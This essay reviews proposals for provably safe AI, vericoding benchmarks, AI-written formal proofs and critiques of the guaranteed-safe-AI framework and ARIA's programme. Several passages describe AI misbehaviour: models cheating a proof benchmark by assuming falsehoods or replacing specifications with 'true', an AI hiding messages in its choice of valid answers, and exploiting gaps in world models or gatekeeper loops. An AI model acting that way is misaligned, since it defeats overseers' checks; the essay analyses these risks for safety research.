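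The specification needs the same protection. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models write programs together with proofs, and had to block several ways of cheating. A model can insert an instruction to assume something false, which lets it prove anything. It can also replace the required result with the word "true", which leaves it nothing to prove.

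### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro base the "only path" claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, a statement that is true in every situation where a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. Since every computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful enough AI may find that way, and will use it if the AI is malicious.

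For a small device with a complete description, the first part is correct and doesn't need Gödel. A device with three bits of memory has only eight states, so an engineer can list every state it can reach from its starting state. If the list includes a dangerous state, the path to that state is the violation. Otherwise, the list is a proof of safety.

A 300-bit system has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, too many for anyone to list. A proof shorter than that list has to exploit some regularity in the design. Most computer scientists expect the problem classes NP and PSPACE to be different, which would mean that some safe systems have no short proof of safety. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

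An attacker also has a search problem. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues exists, but nobody without the key can feasibly find it. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the same kind of difficulty, because their provable contracts check digital signatures. Anyone has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of guessing a 256-bit secret key, so "nobody without the key can ever sign" is false and can't be proved. Cryptographers prove that forgery would take an infeasible amount of computation if certain mathematical problems are hard, but they haven't proved that those problems are hard. By the standard of the completeness argument, Tegmark and Omohundro's own infrastructure can be violated, though it could still be secure enough in practice.

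The axioms may also describe the device badly. If they leave out what a lock does in a power cut, they allow for the possibility that it opens, so nobody can prove from them that it stays shut, even if the real lock has a spring that holds it. The opposite mistake is worse, because a proof can wrongly show that the lock is secure when the axioms omit a way in that a burglar knows. Tegmark and Omohundro list measuring and limiting such errors among the challenges still to solve.

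The paper's narrower claim, that proof may be the only *guaranteed* way to control a superintelligent machine, still stands. It is fair to ask people who promise certainty by other means how they would guarantee it. But the claim does not mean that every unproved system will fail, and a developer could meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year without a proof of perfect safety. Tegmark (2023) took a softer line in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk he gave that December. He wanted to outlaw AGI that lacked provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared this to the rules for medicines.

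### How the forecast about proofs has fared

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet verify software on its own, but they were hopeful that it soon would. In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates for what his group calls vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. The rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

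These figures come from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, of whom Tegmark is one. They count a task as solved if any of nine language models solved it, usually within five attempts. The best single model in each language did less well:

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Rust (with the Verus verifier) | 44.3% | 30.9% |
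| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

Dafny is easier than Rust because it fills in many proof steps automatically and its whole numbers have no maximum size. In Rust, the prover must also show that no number grows too large for its allotted memory.

Most tasks require one function, and a solution usually takes fewer than 100 lines. One task is to add two binary numbers given as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the output to be another such list whose value equals the sum of the inputs. On the 62 tasks of this kind, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers, at least one model succeeded on 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust, even with ten attempts.

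The researchers inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The proofs were valid, but roughly a quarter of them didn't prove what the benchmark's designers had intended.

Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% is one model's score, but the 96% combines several models' results. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, still a large improvement.

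All of those models are now old, and by October 2026 AI was verifying software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that no input would make the test fail.

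EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs. The proofs assume that each program is single-threaded, is compiled for RISC-V processors, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a mathematical model of Linux. A small, trusted part of Rocq, a proof system, checked them. Claude first had to patch bugs in some of the libraries, and there were other targets it could not prove.

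The work took a few weeks. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). But the seL4 proof shows that the system's core meets its specification, whereas the new proofs mostly show that programs do not crash. An image library that always returned a blank picture would pass unless the fuzz test itself checked the picture.

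*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports extending the method to x86 processors, which are far more common and more complicated, with a checked proof about a complete Linux program. Like Claude's proofs, this one is about the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot undermine it.

Proofs about source code often leave a larger gap. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang describe how AI agents translated 16% of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and proved theorems about the translation. The work produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But the agents checked that the translation matched the original only by testing each piece on tens of thousands of inputs. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 runs without a mismatch would still allow the two to differ on one input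 in 10,000.

Proof was the most laborious part of verification in 2023. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has since moved to writing specifications and models. Keles (2026) agrees in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made verification mainstream, but adds that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

So the forecast about proof was largely right. Proof has also begun to improve computer security, the early benefit that Tegmark and Omohundro expected, because many security properties are easy to state exactly. Secure software would make it harder for an AI to break into other computers, whether or not anyone understands the AI.

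### Turning a network into code

There is much less to report on the other forecast, that AI would convert what large networks have learned into verified code. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark showed a small example he had worked on with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic procedure then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data.

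Addition suits this treatment unusually well. The familiar method goes like this:

```
carry = 0
for each position, starting from the right:
    s = digit of a + digit of b + carry
    write 1 if s is odd, otherwise 0
    carry = 1 if s is 2 or more, otherwise 0
write the final carry
```

After *k* positions, the number written so far plus carry × 2ᵏ equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last *k* digits of *a* and *b*. Each pass through the loop keeps this true, which proves the program correct for numbers of any length. The proof is short because the program has to remember only one bit, the carry. Addition also has an exact definition, which serves as the program's specification. Summarising legal documents has no such definition, so even if a network that does this were perfectly translated into code, there would be no specification of a correct summary to prove the code against.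 A prover could still establish narrower properties, such as that the code never contacts another computer.

Tegmark thinks that most of a language model's parameters store facts and a much smaller part holds its algorithms. He suggested that researchers could move the facts into a database and prove things about the algorithms alone. This would leave less to prove, though a correct algorithm will still give wrong answers from wrong facts.

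By November 2025 Tegmark could report success rates for AI-written proofs, but he had only a conjecture about extracting what a network knows as code. He said that cats cannot write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs, so the fraction a network can export should grow with its intelligence. The human evidence for this is mixed, because people have written down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise a friend's face.

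Research on large models has not come close to matching the result for the adder. Natural language autoencoders describe what a model is doing but cannot replace any part of it. Gross and colleagues proved their results only for tiny networks.

Tegmark's conjecture would also create a timing problem. If the most intelligent networks are the best at exporting their knowledge, developers will have to build and run those networks before they get the safe code. Tegmark and Omohundro warned in 2023 that a system might need to reach AGI before it could put its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, they proposed having a second AI reverse-engineer the first, but someone would still have to train the first one.

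## Can a proof make a system safe in the physical world?

A proof that a program stays within an array's bounds depends only on the program and the computer it runs on. A proof that a robot won't hurt anyone also needs a mathematical description of the robot's surroundings, and it fails if that description is wrong. Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and 14 other researchers took up this problem in May 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper proposes putting three components between an AI and the world. A world model is a mathematical description of the AI's environment, used to predict the effects of its actions. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit.

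Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second. The world model includes the assumptions that the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second, and that nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot must never touch anyone while it is moving. From top speed, the robot needs at most 1 second and 1 metre to stop, and a person walking towards it covers at most 2 metres in that second. If a simple controller brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, the robot will have stopped by the time they could meet.

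The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the AI that drives the robot the rest of the time, or to predict where people will walk. But it no longer guarantees safety if there is oil on the floor, someone runs, or the sensors miss a person.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the grades:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
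|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Safety specification | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | A complete formal account of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

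A guarantee can be a proof that something never happens or a limit on its probability, such as "at most a 1% chance that this part overheats".

Several people who commented on Andrew Dickson's August 2024 critique said he had overlooked much of this. He had written that advocates mostly expected proofs of a 0% failure rate, and one commenter called part of his argument a straw man. Dickson replied that a DNA synthesis machine that makes a pathogen 1% of the time is hardly better than one with no guarantee, because attackers will look for the failures. The commenters describe the framework correctly, but for catastrophic risks the limit on the probability of failure would have to be so low that the world model would need to be almost perfect.

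### The gap between the model and the world

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor broke. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

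This is good evidence that verified software can run in an unsafe machine. It is weaker evidence against world models, because the engineers did not try to model the whole landing.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. They also give a formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

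Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is far stricter. A system that acts once an hour takes 8,760 steps a year, so ε would have to be about one in a trillion. Nobody could confirm that just by watching the system, so the model helps only if there are other reasons to trust it, such as a basis in well-tested physics.

Another safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup system when they disagree. If the warehouse robot's brakes get weaker, the monitor can lower its speed limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist and another critic of the framework, likes monitors but thinks they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. I think that is too harsh when the guarantee depends on a model, because the monitor checks whether the model still holds. But the monitor has to detect the error before someone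 gets hurt, and it may detect the oil only when the robot is already braking for a person.

Omohundro points out that engineers already handle a complicated world with simplified models and design rules. One commenter objected that those rules assume a well-meaning engineer. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept could likewise exploit whatever the world model leaves out.

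### How much detail a model needs

Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were that simple.

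The simulation would also need accurate starting data. By 2024, a project at Google had mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Nora Ammann, one of the researchers behind the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a guarantee needs an accurate model, but not an exact one. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be right without giving the temperature. She calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that could happen, and probably for some things that couldn't. The warehouse model does this by allowing people to walk in any direction, so it needs no data about their brains.

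Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers could not easily model the soft rubber on the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as she concedes, nobody has proved a limit on the error of that approximation.

Overapproximation can also make a robot less useful. The robot has to stop whenever anyone comes within 3 metres, so in a crowded warehouse it would hardly move. If the model allowed people to move at any speed, no distance would be safe. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find approximations that are both sound and useful for the problems that matter.

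Ammann thinks the method suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and the behaviour of particular people matters little. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She thereby concedes one of Dickson's examples, a chatbot that provably never misinforms anyone, and leaves out much of what people use AI for.

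### Two proofs about DNA

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make part of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI should produce only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

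In a comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant a machine that would refuse any sequence not on a biosafety board's approved list, not one that could work out which sequences were safe. The commenter who accused Dickson of attacking a straw man made a similar point, quoting a line from Dalrymple and colleagues about machines that cannot make "certain pathogens".

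But the harder version that the critics discuss comes from the proposals themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro's wording requires it, and so does another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit.

To prove a sequence harmless, we would need a definition of harm and a model of everything the sequence could do in a body. Ammann suggests a shortcut for viruses. A virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone, so a verifier could check whether any of its proteins would let it into a cell. This would require modelling tiny patches of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies and miss harms that don't involve infection, such as toxins. Ammann says the wider screening system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities.

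Proving that a machine obeys a list is much easier. The program could be as simple as this:

```
if the regulator's signature for this sequence is valid:
    make the sequence
else:
    refuse
```

The only instruction to make DNA comes after the check, so the program cannot reach it without a valid signature. The proof involves no biology, because people have already decided what belongs on the list. If the list contains banned sequences, the machine will make a dangerous one that nobody has thought to ban. A list of approved sequences avoids this, but researchers must wait for the board to approve each new sequence, and the board must judge its safety without a proof.

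The software proof also doesn't establish that the chemistry follows the program. In *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, Srimokla and Petrie (2026) describe a preliminary design that screens each request, requires a recent signature from a regulator, and uses sensors to check that the machine is making what the regulator approved. They hope it will stop skilled hobbyists and small teams, but they don't expect it to stop a well-resourced state or someone who builds their own machine. They also acknowledge that current screening tools have gaps.

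This would still be a large improvement. When Srimokla and Petrie wrote, there was no mandatory screening for benchtop machines apart from export controls.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a perfect proof about a DNA machine might not apply to the one in the laboratory. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the circuits match the design, or whether someone has added a backdoor. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the hardware at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continuous, intrusive inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

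Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular device. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that erase the device's secret keys if anyone tampers with it, so that it can no longer identify itself as the approved machine. The buyer still has to trust the sensors and the factory, but that is less work than inspecting every wire. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme she now directs, Ammann includes the problem among the challenges that need further work.

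### A black box behind a gate

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, and says he was offered co-authorship. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use, and he favours formal verification in general. But he considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large to verify usefully.

Russell starts from the same premise but concludes that developers should build AI differently, whereas Hatfield-Dodds concludes that people expect too much of verification. He would rather they work out which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't cause harm. Ammann and Omohundro also accept the premise for large models, but they reply that the verifier only has to check what the model proposes to do, as it does for the warehouse robot.

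Hatfield-Dodds says this just moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. But moving it can help a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A short program can check that every move is legal, whatever network chose it. The world model for an assistant that advises people on their lives would have to include people, and may be no simpler than the assistant.

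He also argues that ordinary software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best. This is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with verified code, but a smaller one for a framework that keeps the network and checks its output. Such a framework can still lose business to an unchecked rival, because it can do only tasks that someone has specified formally. One commenter asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work that would be. She replied that more fields are suitable than people might think, but gave no figure.

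Some advocates hope to avoid agents altogether and build tools that only answer questions. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would not last, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a loop:

```
repeat:
    action = tool("What should the robot do next?")
    robot.do(action)
```

Omohundro's answer amounts to adding a line between the last two lines of the loop, so that the robot acts only if the tool supplies a valid proof that the action is safe. This works if the line is included, but whoever writes the loop can leave it out, so Omohundro wants the robot's hardware to require the proof.

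A clever AI might also hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Few practical problems have only one acceptable solution, so she would accept a looser limit on the number of bits.

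### What ARIA has delivered

The main attempt to build all this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple set out its original aims in early 2024. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a world model.

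ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple stopped the programme's plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA then cancelled its next funding round for physical applications. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same AI without one, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

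By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director and thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have tested proofs about physical systems most directly, though it did not say that such proofs had failed. It has yet to report a working system with a guarantee about its physical effects. The team on one early project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the framework was less than a year old, which was a reasonable answer then but is weaker now.

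ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack the software. It has not yet announced the winners of an earlier call for such work. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Ammann writes that its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter designed to carry a crew. Those proofs covered the software, and would not have stopped the helicopter from crashing in a storm.

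Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software too, but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Other commenters disagreed about how separate the two are, because better security would also make it harder to steal a powerful model.

### How much AI has helped

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he doubted that it would help much with models and specifications. He predicted that major help against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems, so adding AI systems with the ability of a human expert might not change much.

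That prediction no longer holds for software. AI wrote security proofs for 123 code libraries in a few weeks, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning track because general models were improving so quickly. Dickson underestimated the effect of making expert work fast and cheap.

His doubts about the physical world have held up better. AI can draft a formal model and look for cases where it gives absurd results, but Ammann wants human experts to audit the models, since a mistake in one could undermine every proof that relies on that model. AI also cannot deduce a missing measurement, such as how well a robot brakes on a wet floor, so someone has to run the experiment. According to Ammann's 2026 plan, verifiers in fields such as epidemiology and climate science may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.
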